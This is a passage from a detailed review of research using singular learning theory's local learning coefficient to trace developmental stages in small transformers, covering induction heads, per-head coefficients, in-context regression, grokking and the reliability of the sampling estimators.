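| 6,500–8,500 | falls | previous-token heads develop | Olsson and colleagues |
| 8,500–17,000 | rises | induction heads form and in-context learning improves | Olsson and colleagues |
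| 17,000–50,000 | mostly stops rising | no significant change found | none |

In the first 900 steps, the network learns bigram statistics (which token tends to follow which). The network comes closest to matching the bigram frequencies in the training data at about step 900, when its predictions are 0.3 nats worse than the frequencies themselves. On a geometric average, it then gives the next token about three quarters of the probability that the frequencies give it. The match later gets worse because the network starts to use more than the current token.

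Between steps 900 and 6,500, the network learned to use position. Before step 900, deleting the positional information barely changed the loss at any position tested, and afterwards it increased the loss. By step 6,400, the vectors that encode position lay roughly along a line, with a single direction accounting for 94 percent of their variation. This makes it easier for a head to attend to several recent tokens at once.

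The network also learned common sequences of three and four tokens in this stage. GPT-2's designers built its full vocabulary by merging frequent combinations of characters, so Hoogland and colleagues found such sequences by splitting entries from it with the smaller vocabulary. "Linux" becomes L, in and ux, for example, and the network got much better at finishing such words. To separate learning these sequences from learning to use context in general, Hoogland and colleagues compared the loss on the last token of each sequence with the loss at the same position in ordinary text.

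Between 6,500 and 8,500 steps, two heads in the first layer increasingly attend to the token just before the current one. The induction circuit needs these previous-token heads. Their scores keep rising between 8,500 and 17,000 steps, when two heads in the second layer become induction heads, as their rising prefix-matching scores show. The in-context learning score of Olsson and colleagues drops over the same period, which means the network gains more from a long context. Hoogland and colleagues also repeated Anthropic's test on the opening of the first Harry Potter novel and found the same improvement in predicting later appearances of "Dursley".

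The boundaries only roughly mark when changes begin. Before step 6,500, the second-layer heads that would later form part of the induction circuit had already started to read from the part of the network's internal state that the first-layer heads write to. Some first-layer heads were also already paying more attention to the previous token. The researchers conclude that the circuit starts to form before the network's outputs or attention patterns measurably change. The evidence for this comes from composition scores, which Anthropic researchers defined in 2021 to measure how much one head reads from another, and not from the LLC.

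### What was new and what was recovered

The induction circuit was already known, and the analysis recovered it. Each training step processes about 102,000 tokens, so the circuit formed between roughly 0.7 and 1.7 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues reported a later window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, but the two studies trained their networks differently, and in both, the heads formed as the networks got better at using context. The scores from 2022 would have been enough to date the circuit without the local learning coefficient.

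The results on the earlier training stages added more. Anthropic's researchers had found that networks without attention layers learn bigrams, one-layer networks learn slightly longer patterns, and two-layer networks learn induction. Hoogland and colleagues showed that one two-layer network passes through a similar sequence during training. But the bigram and n-gram scores that show this don't require the LLC. The LLC curve gave a reason to look for changes at about steps 900 and 6,500, neither of which stands out in the loss.

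The LLC needs no prior knowledge of the mechanism, only the network, its data and a well-tuned sampler, whereas a measure built for a known mechanism requires someone to understand it first. However, the LLC does not explain the change it detects. To interpret the stages, the researchers tried a range of measures, guided by a good idea of what a two-layer attention-only network learns. From 17,000 steps onwards they had no such guide and found nothing. In three of five runs with different seeds, this last stretch split further, but they drew no conclusions because the estimates are noisy so late in training.

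The curvature of the loss reveals part of the same structure. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) later compared, on the same network, the LLC with the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. The trace showed the boundaries at about 900 and 8,500 steps, but not the one between the n-gram stage and the next stage. After 17,000 steps it kept rising, while the LLC mostly stopped rising. The trace takes about as much computation as the LLC and is easier to tune, but it was less stable when calculated for separate heads.

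The first version of the 2024 paper also used a method from outside SLT. The researchers recorded the network's outputs on a fixed set of texts throughout training, reduced them to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, and looked for sharp turns in the resulting path. One of the turns in the language model corresponded to the induction mechanism. Random walks can produce similar curves, so the researchers accepted only turns that appeared at the same time in several projections.

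The stage boundary at 6,500 steps is therefore the LLC's most distinctive contribution among the boundaries in this network, since neither the loss nor the Hessian trace reveals it. The LLC falls during the stage that begins there, and the researchers find this stage the hardest to explain.

### The fall between 6,500 and 8,500 steps

A falling LLC means that the network becomes simpler in SLT's sense, even while it is acquiring new mechanisms. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may be related to interactions between heads and leave it for others to investigate. Theories of how networks learn, including the theory of deep linear networks and the standard picture of successive Bayesian transitions, usually describe growing complexity. Watanabe's formula favours the simpler of two solutions with the same loss, but Hoogland and colleagues note that an ideal Bayesian learner would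 not have settled on the more complex one first. They call a full theoretical account an open problem.

The fall in the two-layer network's LLC may have nothing to do with induction heads. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer version, which cannot form induction heads. Its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, and a bump in the loss followed, as in the two-layer network. The researchers did not investigate this closely. If the LLC fell for the same reason in both networks, that reason cannot be the formation of a circuit that needs two layers.

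The evidence that the fall is real is mixed. All five seeds of the two-layer network showed the same first four stages, so the fall is not specific to one training run. Wang and colleagues then re-estimated the original network's LLC on other collections of text and code instead of the training data. The curve kept its overall shape on most of them. But the fall flattened out on children's stories and on texts in several human and programming languages, and it came slightly earlier on the other collections, between 5,500 and 8,000 steps.

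They attribute these differences to the sampler rather than the texts, because they had raised the effective sample size in the estimator from 23 to 30. If they are right, a 30 percent change in one setting is enough to flatten the feature that distinguishes the LLC from the Hessian trace. This would be an example of the dependence on scale that Vaintrob describes, in a network whose true LLC is unknown. Running the estimator at a range of sample sizes around the peak and the trough would show whether the fall persists, and would take little compute compared with the original experiment.

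### Causes and generality

In February 2024 the paper was titled *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. A later version was titled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, and the next replaced "Drives" with "and". The text of the "Drives" version did not support the causal claim in its title, because Hoogland and colleagues write there only that the stages coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, and that establishing a causal link was beyond the paper's scope. Their arguments about simplification assume that certain weights become exactly zero, which never quite happens in practice. Even if the arguments are right, they may not account for the whole decrease in the LLC. The relation between Bayesian learning and gradient descent has still not been established.

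The experiment could not show that degeneracy drives development, because the researchers only observed training. They measured the loss landscape around each saved network and recorded what the network could do at that step. A change in the network's structure could have caused the change in the LLC, or the statistics of the text could have caused both. Testing the causal claim would require an intervention, such as training with a penalty that makes the weights more or less degenerate and checking whether the induction heads form at a different time.

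Hoogland and colleagues also present the two networks as case studies and do not claim that the stages are universal. They expect that other architectures, data or training settings may lead to different development. The agreement across seeds shows only that the sequence is stable when the initial weights and data order vary. The sequence was already different in the one-layer network. Both networks best matched the bigram frequencies at step 900, but by then the one-layer network's LLC curve had already passed one boundary. This match therefore ended the first stage in the two-layer network and the second stage in the one-layer network.

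Researchers can find stages in the formation of induction heads without SLT. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from randomly chosen Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. The networks started with uniform predictions, then predicted from how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence, and then moved rapidly to the correct method, which uses how often each symbol had followed the current one. Hoogland and colleagues cite this as a progression similar to the one they found. Because Edelman and colleagues had designed the task, they knew the simple and correct strategies and could check the networks' predictions against each. They also found evidence that the simpler solution may delay the correct one, a claim about mechanism that an LLC curve would not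 provide. The LLC has the advantage only where nobody knows the strategies in advance, as with much of natural text, which is also where the interpretation of the stages is least certain.

### The LLC of a single head

The LLC of the whole network cannot show which part of it is changing or which data cause the change. Wang and colleagues therefore refined the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined version is the LLC of one component, such as an attention head, with all other weights frozen. For the data-refined version, they calculated the loss on a different data set from the one the network trained on. They also combined the two, for example by estimating the LLC of one head on computer code.

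Their definition expresses λ in bits. If V(ε) is the volume of settings of the chosen weights that keep the loss within ε of its current value, then

λ = −log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)]

as ε approaches zero. This is the number of additional bits one needs to specify weights that are twice as close to the best loss. For the one-parameter loss w², halving ε shrinks the interval by a factor of √2, so it takes half a bit, which agrees with λ = 1/2. For a head, a higher value means that one has to specify its weights in more detail to reach a given improvement in the loss.

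Wang and colleagues estimated the refined LLC of all 16 heads over the original training run. To check whether the curves were meaningful, they also classified the heads independently, using a method described in the preprint (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024). They replaced each head's output with its average and searched 100,000 samples of the training data for the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most. A program then sorted these cases into induction patterns, matching brackets, sequences with gaps, and ordinary short sequences. Each head was labelled with the pattern that explained the largest share of its cases, even if that was well under half, and the researchers then inspected the cases by hand.

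The first layer has two previous-token heads, one head that attends mostly to the current token, and five "multigram" heads that memorize common combinations of tokens. The second layer has the two induction heads and six multigram heads. Among these, one predicts numbers, prices and phrases such as "years ago", another predicts the vocabulary of news reports, and a third closes brackets and quotation marks.

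The heads' LLC curves start out similar and diverge during training, but the curves for heads of the same type mostly stay together. Wang and colleagues checked this with four clustering algorithms. All four put the two induction heads in a group of their own when set to find three groups of second-layer heads. The result was less clear in the first layer, where only two of the algorithms recovered exactly the three types. The others put the current-token head with the previous-token heads and split the multigram heads. There are so few heads that the placement of one or two can change the result.

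In the second layer, heads that store many combinations have higher final LLCs than heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or closing brackets. In each layer, the number of combinations that a multigram head memorizes accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in the final estimate. These results support reading the LLC as a description length, at least for ranking heads. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the values themselves but have reason to believe the order is right.

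At the end of training, ablation ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the LLC. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its output on a different text and measured how much the loss rose. Ranking by Hessian trace also gave a similar order. Ablation takes less computation, and it picked out one unusual first-layer head whose LLC curve resembled those of the others. The LLC separated the current-token head and one of the induction heads more clearly. Overall, the LLC adds little for ranking the heads of a finished network. It is more useful for comparing how heads develop and how they respond to different data.

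Because code repeats variable names and syntax, Wang and colleagues expected induction heads to have higher LLCs on code than on the general training text, and heads that store combinations rare in code to have lower ones. Both expectations were correct. The two induction heads had almost identical LLCs on general text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on code. From this they made a modest prediction that the head specializes in patterns common in code. In the cases where removing it did the most damage, they found more punctuation, special characters and syntax than for the other induction head.

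The LLC curves on code also indicated that the two heads form at different times, with the curve for the code-oriented head peaking several thousand steps after the other. To check this, the researchers removed one head at a time and measured the network's in-context learning score with the other still in place, and the timing agreed. Olsson and colleagues' score could have revealed the delay without the LLC if someone had removed the heads one by one throughout training, but the LLC gave a reason to do so. This is better evidence than the stages of the whole network, because the researchers made a specific claim about a head before testing it by other means.

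### The multigram circuit

Wang and colleagues also used the refined LLCs to look for a mechanism that nobody had described. A single attention head can predict a token from the current token and one earlier token, so a one-layer network can handle simple combinations of tokens. More complex combinations may need heads in different layers to work in combination. The two-layer network begins to behave differently from a one-layer network at about 6,500 to 8,500 steps, so Wang and colleagues expected any such joint computation to start around then and to replace some of what the heads had memorized earlier.

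To test this, they trained a separate one-layer network and used its predictions as the data for the refined LLC, which should then mainly reflect the simple token combinations a head has learned. Early in training, the refined LLC closely followed the ordinary LLC. The two diverged from the stage that begins at 6,500 steps, and the heads seemed to hold relatively less of the simple information. The decline was steep in the heads that became previous-token, current-token or induction heads, which makes sense because they had taken on other roles. The first-layer multigram heads also showed a decline, although ablation showed that they predicted token combinations throughout.

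Wang and colleagues propose that these first-layer heads stopped making some predictions directly and began to prepare information for multigram heads in the second layer. For example, at 8,500 steps one first-layer head helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training it no longer did this and mattered most for closing brackets, which one of the second-layer heads specialized in. Other tasks also moved to the second layer. A first-layer head had predicted "ago" in phrases such as "one year ago", but a second-layer head took over this task. The first-layer head kept only words that end in those letters, such as "Santiago".

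They tested the proposal on nested brackets, where the network has to close a quotation mark before a parenthesis. They removed only the input from the first-layer multigram heads to the second-layer bracket head. The loss on nested brackets rose, and this effect appeared when the first-layer heads seemed to change roles. For brackets without nesting, the same removal hurt performance for a while but made little difference by the end of training. Composition scores agree with this, since the second-layer multigram heads began to read more from the first-layer ones after 8,500 steps.

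Wang and colleagues believe this is the first circuit for nested brackets found in a transformer trained on natural language. The causal test covers one second-layer head on artificial sentences, so the evidence for a general "multigram circuit" is weaker than the evidence for the induction circuit. But Olsson and colleagues had not described this mechanism, and Wang and colleagues found the heads involved using the refined LLC. The mechanism may also partly explain why the LLC of the whole network fell, because heads that give up memorized combinations should become simpler. The timing fits only loosely, since the bracket-related head, one of the clearest examples, still held its old combinations at 8,500 steps, when the fall ended.

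### The same small network as a test bench

Overlapping groups of researchers developed the program's next tools, using the same kind of network. In *Studying Small Language Models with Susceptibilities* (2025), Baker, Wang and colleagues borrowed a concept from physics, where a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to a small outside influence. Here the influence is a slight shift in the data, for example towards code or legal text, and the response is the change in the average value of a quantity tied to one part of the network, such as a head. The average is taken over parameter settings near the trained one.

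Measuring this does not require retraining the network. To first order, the response equals the covariance between that quantity and the change in loss that the shift would cause, multiplied by a negative scale factor. The sampler used to estimate the LLC already produces the parameter settings needed to calculate this covariance. Each susceptibility breaks down into positive and negative contributions from individual tokens. Baker and colleagues calculated the heads' responses to many shifts in the data, and the main patterns in the resulting table separated the induction heads from the multigram heads.

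*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, August 2025) used these numbers to visualize training. Each token in its context has a list of susceptibilities, one for each head. The researchers used UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data on a flat map, to place tokens with similar lists near each other. They drew these maps throughout training and compared the emerging shape to an animal's body plan. The maps show the induction circuit forming, along with a structure the researchers had not known about, which they call the "spacing fin" and connect with counting spaces.

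Researchers now use the induction circuit as a known answer for checking new tools, because Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour on random sequences, without using SLT. A tool that fails to find them in this network is therefore probably at fault. Each time, the researchers first show that the tool recovers the circuit and then present what else it has found.

Each further success of this kind is weaker evidence than the one before, because the researchers know what the tool should find and choose the sampler's settings, the data sets and how to draw the map. They also check new tools against their own results, since the division into induction and multigram heads comes partly from the earlier work with refined LLCs. Findings outside the induction circuit need separate confirmation, such as the ablation that confirmed the bracket mechanism. The spacing fin has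 at least a precedent, since Wang and colleagues had noticed that one first-layer head spread its attention over single spaces at 8,500 steps and had mostly stopped doing so by the end of training.

The one-layer network would make a useful control, because it trains on the same text and cannot form induction heads. One researcher could prepare the networks and another could apply the tool without knowing which was which. If the tool's picture of the induction circuit also appeared in the one-layer network, the picture would not be specific to that circuit, a problem that testing the two-layer network alone could not reveal.

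## Results on problems that Anthropic did not define

Researchers in and around the program have also used the LLC on deep linear networks, image classifiers, regression tasks, modular addition and list sorting, none of which came from Anthropic. The weak-test view would be much stronger if the LLC gave sensible results only on the toy model and on induction heads. For deep linear networks, λ can be calculated exactly, so researchers can check the estimate itself. For the regression tasks, the best possible predictions are known, so researchers can tell what a network has learned, but nobody knows what its λ should be.

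### Deep linear networks

Neither Anthropic problem tests the estimator strictly. In the toy model, exact values of the learning coefficient λ exist for only a few solutions of an 18-parameter network, and nobody has an exact value for any language model. Deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, allow a stricter test. Aoyagi's formula gives their exact λ for any depth, widths and target function, so researchers can check the estimator on hundreds of networks of different shapes. An estimator that happened to suit one shape would fail on others.

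Lau and colleagues created six classes of network, from about 1,000 to about 100 million parameters. They drew the depth and widths at random, with up to 40 hidden layers and widths of up to 3,000 in the largest class. They also lowered the rank of each weight matrix with probability one half, so that it passed on fewer independent signals. They then generated data from each network, started the sampler at that network's parameters and compared the estimate with Aoyagi's exact value. Across 545 runs, the estimates followed the exact values over the whole range of sizes.

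Counting curved directions was enough to find λ for the pentagon in the toy model, but it fails at some solutions of deep linear networks. For example, a network with two weights and output a·b·x has a loss proportional to a²b² when the correct output is zero. At a = b = 0 every second derivative is zero, so the count gives 0, but the true λ is 1/2. An estimator must therefore measure more than curvature to be accurate at such points.

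Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest λ among all the best parameter settings of a network, while the estimate describes the one setting where the sampler starts, so the two can differ, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge. For example, suppose the product of two 2×2 matrices should be zero. If the first matrix is invertible and the second is zero, changing any of the second matrix's four entries raises the loss, so λ is 2. If both matrices have rank one and the second maps every output of the first to zero, only three independent changes raise the loss, so λ is 3/2. Aoyagi's value is 3/2, so a perfect estimate at the first setting would look a third too high. Lau and colleagues do not expect large differences of this kind in their networks, but they are not certain.

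They also checked two of the estimator's shortcuts: its sampler uses small batches of data and accepts every step. On a small ReLU network, they compared it with a standard sampler that uses all the data and rejects steps with large numerical errors. The estimates agreed for data sets of 100 to 100,000 samples, and the small-batch sampler was far faster.

The other check concerned rescaling, which changes a ReLU network's weights without changing its output or its true λ. The estimate stayed the same when the researchers rescaled two layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude. But they had to adapt the sampler's step size to each layer by hand, which they could do because they knew the factor they had applied. In an ordinary network these factors are unknown, so the sampler would have to adjust its step sizes as it runs.

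### Image classifiers

Without exact values, Lau and colleagues looked for consistent differences between networks. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum (how far each training step continues in the direction of earlier ones) from 0 to 0.9, and ran each setting five times.

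Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so it could not explain the differences in accuracy. Penalising large weights also lowered the LLC. The link between lower LLC and higher accuracy agrees with Watanabe's result that a Bayesian learner's excess error is about λ/n. But engineers already knew that these choices affect accuracy, so the pattern would favour the LLC over other measures of complexity only if those measures did not show it.

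The sampler needed manual work here too. Lau and colleagues tuned it once for each group of runs, to keep estimates within a group comparable, then removed negative and diverging estimates by hand. They say these were too rare to change the curves.

In a smaller experiment, they trained a network with 1.9 million parameters on handwritten digits, using either ordinary gradient descent or entropy-SGD. Entropy-SGD minimizes the free energy around the current weights instead of the loss alone. As they expected, entropy-SGD found solutions with a lower LLC than gradient descent did.

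The estimates in both cases were around 1,000, a tiny fraction of the parameter count, but the true values are probably higher because the sampler took only 400 steps. At the settings used, it needs about 1,300 steps to settle in a direction where the loss has a second derivative of 0.01, so gently curved directions contributed less than they should have. Lau and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that chains that are too short give estimates that are too low. The ranking of the two training methods may still be right.

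### In-context linear regression

In 2022, Garg and colleagues proposed a test of in-context learning that uses numbers instead of text. Each sequence has its own hidden vector t, and the network sees pairs (x, y) in which y is the product of t and x plus a little noise. To predict the next y, it has to work out t from the earlier pairs. In one dimension, the pairs (1, 2.1) and (3, 5.8) suggest that t is about 2, so the best prediction for x = 2 is about 4. Statisticians have worked out the best possible method for this problem, so researchers can compare the network with it.

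Hoogland and colleagues trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on this task and divided its training into five stages, using the same procedure as for their language model. In the first 1,000 steps, the network learned to ignore the earlier pairs and predict values close to zero, which is the best guess without context because the hidden vectors average zero. The language model had similarly started by predicting from the current token alone. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, the regression network learned to use the pairs.

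The LLC then fell for 280,000 steps while the network kept improving on typical sequences. Over the same steps, the network got worse at using context when the inputs were unusually large. Hoogland and colleagues divide the fall into two stages, with a boundary at step 126,000. They found no significant change in behaviour or structure after step 320,000.

They also found a possible cause in the weights. A transformer's layer normalization modules rescale the network's internal values and multiply each dimension by a learned weight. During the fall, many of these weights in the final module went to zero, as did many weights in the output layer that follows it, so the prediction came to depend on only a few dimensions. If a dimension has a weight of zero, the values that earlier layers write to it no longer affect the output, so the weights that produce those values are free to vary. This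 lowers λ in the same way as setting a neuron's outgoing weights to zero. Later in the fall, weights also went to zero in earlier modules, particularly the one before the first attention layer.

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse may explain part of the fall in the LLC. Researchers could test this by training the same network with these weights held away from zero. If the LLC still fell by as much, the collapse would not be the main cause.

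This fall is better evidence for the LLC than the one in the language model because it lasted far longer and coincided with a change visible directly in the weights. Hoogland and colleagues also tried Hessian-based measures on this network, but these did not show clear stage boundaries.

But like the fall in the language model, it gives little support to Watanabe's free energy formula, which does not explain why the network passes through the more complex solution first.

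### When memorization replaces a general method

In a variant of the regression task, the hidden vector t always comes from a fixed list of M vectors, called tasks. Raventós and colleagues found in 2023 that a network trained this way can learn either of two methods. One is ridge regression, a standard way of estimating t that also works for vectors outside the list. In the other, the network memorizes the list and averages its entries, giving more weight to those that fit the earlier pairs.

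Suppose the list contains only t = 1 and t = 2, and the noise has a variance of 0.125. After a single pair (1, 2), the memorizing method estimates t at 1.98 and ridge regression at 1.78, so the memorizing method is better if the sequence's t came from the list. But if a sequence has a new t of 1.6 and contains ten pairs (1, 1.6), ridge regression estimates 1.58 and the memorizing method estimates 2.00. More such pairs would move the memorizing method's estimate even closer to 2.

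In 2024, Panwar and colleagues noticed that, for some intermediate values of M, the loss on new tasks fell during training and then rose again. The networks seemed to learn the general method and later lose it. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the LLC to explain this change. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters for 150,000 steps, all from the same initial weights, with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. They also trained one network on an unlimited supply of tasks.

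With up to 128 tasks, the networks ended close to the memorizing method. With 182 or 256 tasks, they ended between that method and ridge regression, and with 362 or more, they ended close to ridge regression. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

To see this in the networks' predictions, Carroll and colleagues recorded every saved network's outputs on the same 512 sequences and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis. The paths for intermediate M bent towards ridge regression before turning to the memorizing method. Carroll and colleagues relied on these turns only because the loss on new tasks showed the same change.

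Their explanation uses the two main terms of Watanabe's formula. They expected the memorizing solution to have a lower loss at every M, but with an advantage that shrinks as M grows. They also expected its LLC to grow with M, because a longer list takes more precision to store. This gives three cases:

- With few tasks, the memorizing solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, so training should go straight to it.
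- With an intermediate number, it has a lower loss but a higher LLC, so training should reach ridge regression first and leave it later.
- With many tasks, its advantage in loss is too small to outweigh its complexity within the length of training, so the network should stay with ridge regression.

The measurements support much of this. As M grew, the gap in loss shrank and the LLC estimates for memorizing networks rose. The estimates passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where networks began to approach ridge regression before memorizing. This crossing is the best evidence for the explanation, because the estimates could have stayed above or below the ridge value for every M.

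However, the estimates stopped rising above 32 tasks, though Carroll and colleagues had expected them to keep rising. They suggest that the trained networks may only partly carry out the memorizing method. The third case is also largely untested, because no network trained on many tasks learned to memorize them, so there was no memorizing solution to measure.

For each M, they could measure only the network's final solution. They used the final networks trained on many tasks as a substitute for the general solution that a network passes through in mid-training. They warn that the solutions that influence training may differ from the ones where it ends.

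The sampler's settings are another weakness. With n = 154 million training sequences, the usual temperature rule gives an effective sample size nβ of about 8 million. Carroll and colleagues used 30, after looking for a range in which the estimate did not depend on the step size. At that setting, each unit of the LLC estimate corresponds to an average rise of 0.03 in the loss, so the estimates describe a wide region around each network and Vaintrob's objection about scale applies to them.

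Carroll and colleagues also expected that a network would move away from ridge regression later with more tasks to memorize. This happened, but there is a simpler explanation. The table shows when the loss on new tasks was lowest, which marks the start of the move. Each training step used 1,024 sequences, so one can calculate how many sequences from each task the network had trained on by then.

| Number of tasks | Final method | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Sequences seen per task by that step |
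|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | memorizing | 2,570 | 164,000 |
| 32 | memorizing | 3,180 | 102,000 |
| 64 | memorizing | 9,200 | 147,000 |
| 128 | memorizing | 14,700 | 118,000 |
| 256 | between the two | 29,700 | 119,000 |

The number of tasks grows by a factor of 16 from the first row to the last, but the number of sequences per task stays between 100,000 and 165,000. Perhaps a network needs to train on about that many sequences from each task to memorize it. This would produce the same delay without any role for λ, though it would not explain why the LLC curves cross where they do.

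Other researchers have explained a similar loss of in-context learning in classification tasks. Carroll and colleagues describe a model by Nguyen and Reddy in which a network acquires in-context learning faster than it memorizes. Chan and colleagues proposed that in-context learning is more accurate for rare classes until the network has seen enough examples of them. Carroll and colleagues consider their own account a more general explanation of why training favors different solutions at different times.

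Watanabe's formula does not account for the networks that never left ridge regression. For any finite list of tasks, the memorizing solution has a slightly lower loss, so with enough data the posterior must favor it. The networks with 362 tasks or more showed no sign of moving to it by the end of training. Carroll and colleagues list possible reasons, including too little training, too small a network, a loss of the ability to learn, and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. Their preliminary analysis did not distinguish between these.

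### Modular addition and list sorting

The modular addition problem comes from research at OpenAI, where Power and colleagues discovered grokking. In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples before it learns the general rule, the reverse of the order in the regression networks. The addition table for a clock with 113 hours has 12,769 entries. A network that has learned the rule can calculate the answers instead of storing each training example separately.

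Panickssery and Vaintrob's LLC estimates, from a hackathon project, followed this difference in description length. The LLC estimate for the regression networks also increased with the amount of information they had to store, at least up to 32 tasks.

Grokking fits less easily into the account of successive Bayesian transitions. Carroll and colleagues point out that the memorizing and general solutions have equal loss, and that the general one is simpler. Their trade-off, in which a network's loss falls as its complexity rises, does not cover a change from the first solution to the second. They suggest that the lower-order terms of the free energy might explain it.

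For example, suppose the general solution's λ is lower by 50 but its constant term is higher by 300. The memorizing solution then has the lower free energy up to about 400 samples, and the general one has it above that. Nobody can check this without knowing the constants. The explanation would also have to account for why the change occurs late in training when the number of samples stays fixed.

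*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies SLT to grokking and cites the hackathon project. Vaintrob now favours the mean field account.

List sorting is useful for a similar reason, since researchers can work out in advance how a small transformer could sort a list. Bagiński and Kolly had argued that a single attention head is enough for lists of fixed length. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) tracks how structure forms in networks trained on this task, and Timaeus included list sorting in the evidence for its claim that networks learn in stages. The task came from outside Anthropic, but the study was not independent of the program, since Hoogland supervised it and Murfet commented on it.

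### How reliable the sampler is

The program has reported LLC estimates for models with billions of parameters, but it has checked estimates against exact values only up to about 100 million parameters. For larger models, researchers can check only whether repeated estimates agree with one another. The most thorough study of the sampler is *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025). The study is critical but not independent, since Hoogland is one of the program's founders.

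Proofs that a sampler of this kind converges usually assume that the gradient of the loss grows at most linearly with distance from the solution. In the two-weight network with loss (1 − ab)², the gradient grows roughly with the cube of the weights when both are large. A step that goes too far then leads to a larger gradient and an even larger step, so the sampler can diverge. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the usual assumptions fail for every deep linear network with two or more layers. They regard the sampler's success near a solution as an open problem.

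Their benchmark also closes the gap in the comparison by Lau and colleagues, using newer mathematical results by Lehalleur and Rimányi to calculate the LLC of the exact parameter setting where the sampler starts. This let them compare two kinds of solution in the same network. Special solutions are the most degenerate, while generic solutions are drawn more freely and are usually less degenerate. The calculation for generic solutions becomes too slow for large networks, so that part of the benchmark stops at about 10,000 parameters.

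They tested five samplers. Lau, Chen, Hoogland and Carroll and their colleagues used the plain one, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), in their experiments. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD adapt the step size for each parameter using the recent size of its gradient. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum, with friction to control it. The table shows how each sampler performed on the small networks at its best step size.

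| Sampler | At the most degenerate solutions | At generic solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | too low, with a wide spread | accurate |
| RMSPropSGLD | accurate or slightly too high | consistently too high |
| AdamSGLD | accurate or slightly too high | consistently too high |
| SGHMC | fairly accurate | more precise |
| SGNHT | fairly accurate | more precise |

Larger steps did not correct the low SGLD estimates and caused more runs to fail numerically. Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain why the two adaptive samplers gave estimates that were too high at generic solutions.

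On larger networks, with about a million to 100 million parameters, only the most degenerate solutions could be tested. The adaptive samplers did best there because they were accurate over a wider range of step sizes. In the networks with about 10 million parameters, SGLD also reached an average error of zero at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs diverged at those settings. The adaptive samplers also ranked networks by LLC more reliably over a range of step sizes, and most uses of the LLC need only the ranking.

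If SGLD underestimates the LLC mainly where the landscape is very degenerate, then a network that moves into such a region will seem to simplify more than it does. The fall in the regression network's LLC may therefore be exaggerated, although the collapse of its layer normalization weights suggests that the LLC did fall. Hitchcock and Hoogland found the bias only in deep linear networks, so checking whether it affects the regression network would require repeating that experiment with another sampler.

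They did compare the two samplers on a language model with four attention layers, tracking the LLC of a single head through training at several step sizes. RMSPropSGLD gave similar curves across step sizes, but SGLD did not. When the step was too large, RMSPropSGLD failed with an obvious numerical error, while SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate value. Nobody knows the true LLC of this head, so the comparison shows that RMSPropSGLD is more consistent, but not that its estimates are correct.

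In the benchmark's deep linear networks, λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of best solutions. In other networks, λ can be lower than this but not higher. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, but its λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2. The benchmark therefore doesn't test the estimator on flatness where a direction adds less than 1/2 to λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn against extending their results to other networks without taking this into account.

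The definition of λ also requires the loss to be a negative log likelihood. The usual training loss for a transformer does not strictly qualify, because it adds up the losses on predictions for overlapping parts of the same text. Hoogland and colleagues repeated their estimates with a loss that does qualify and found no significant difference.

The sampler's settings cause more trouble. Lau and colleagues write that one has to tune them separately for each network size, and *Measuring Dead Directions* shows how far an estimate can shift when the settings come from a different network. Researchers could reduce this problem by publishing each LLC curve at several step sizes and effective sample sizes, and with at least two samplers. This is practical for a small transformer, since Carroll and colleagues needed about one TPU-hour to estimate the LLC over a whole training run, and three or four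 to train the network.

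## Who chose the program's questions and who took up its methods

Later events can test two of the three views. If Anthropic's problems narrowed the program, its studies should have stayed close to those problems. If the problems gave SLT a fair test and it passed, other researchers should have taken up its methods, although cost and fashion also affect which methods people use. The program had mostly moved on to other problems by 2025. Outside use has grown more slowly, and the most detailed outside test so far is partly critical.

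### From transitions to training data

By early 2025 Timaeus had moved from explaining transitions one by one to tracing how training data shape a network's algorithms. Transitions are still part of this work, but only as one feature of the learning process.

Researchers in the program study the link from data to algorithms mainly with susceptibilities, which measure how a model responds to small shifts in the data. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) calculated them for Pythia-14M, a small, openly released language model. They grouped tokens that caused similar responses and found 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, code structure and mathematical notation. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a separate method that splits a network's activity into many rarely active components. The other half could be structure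 that the autoencoders missed or artefacts of the clustering.

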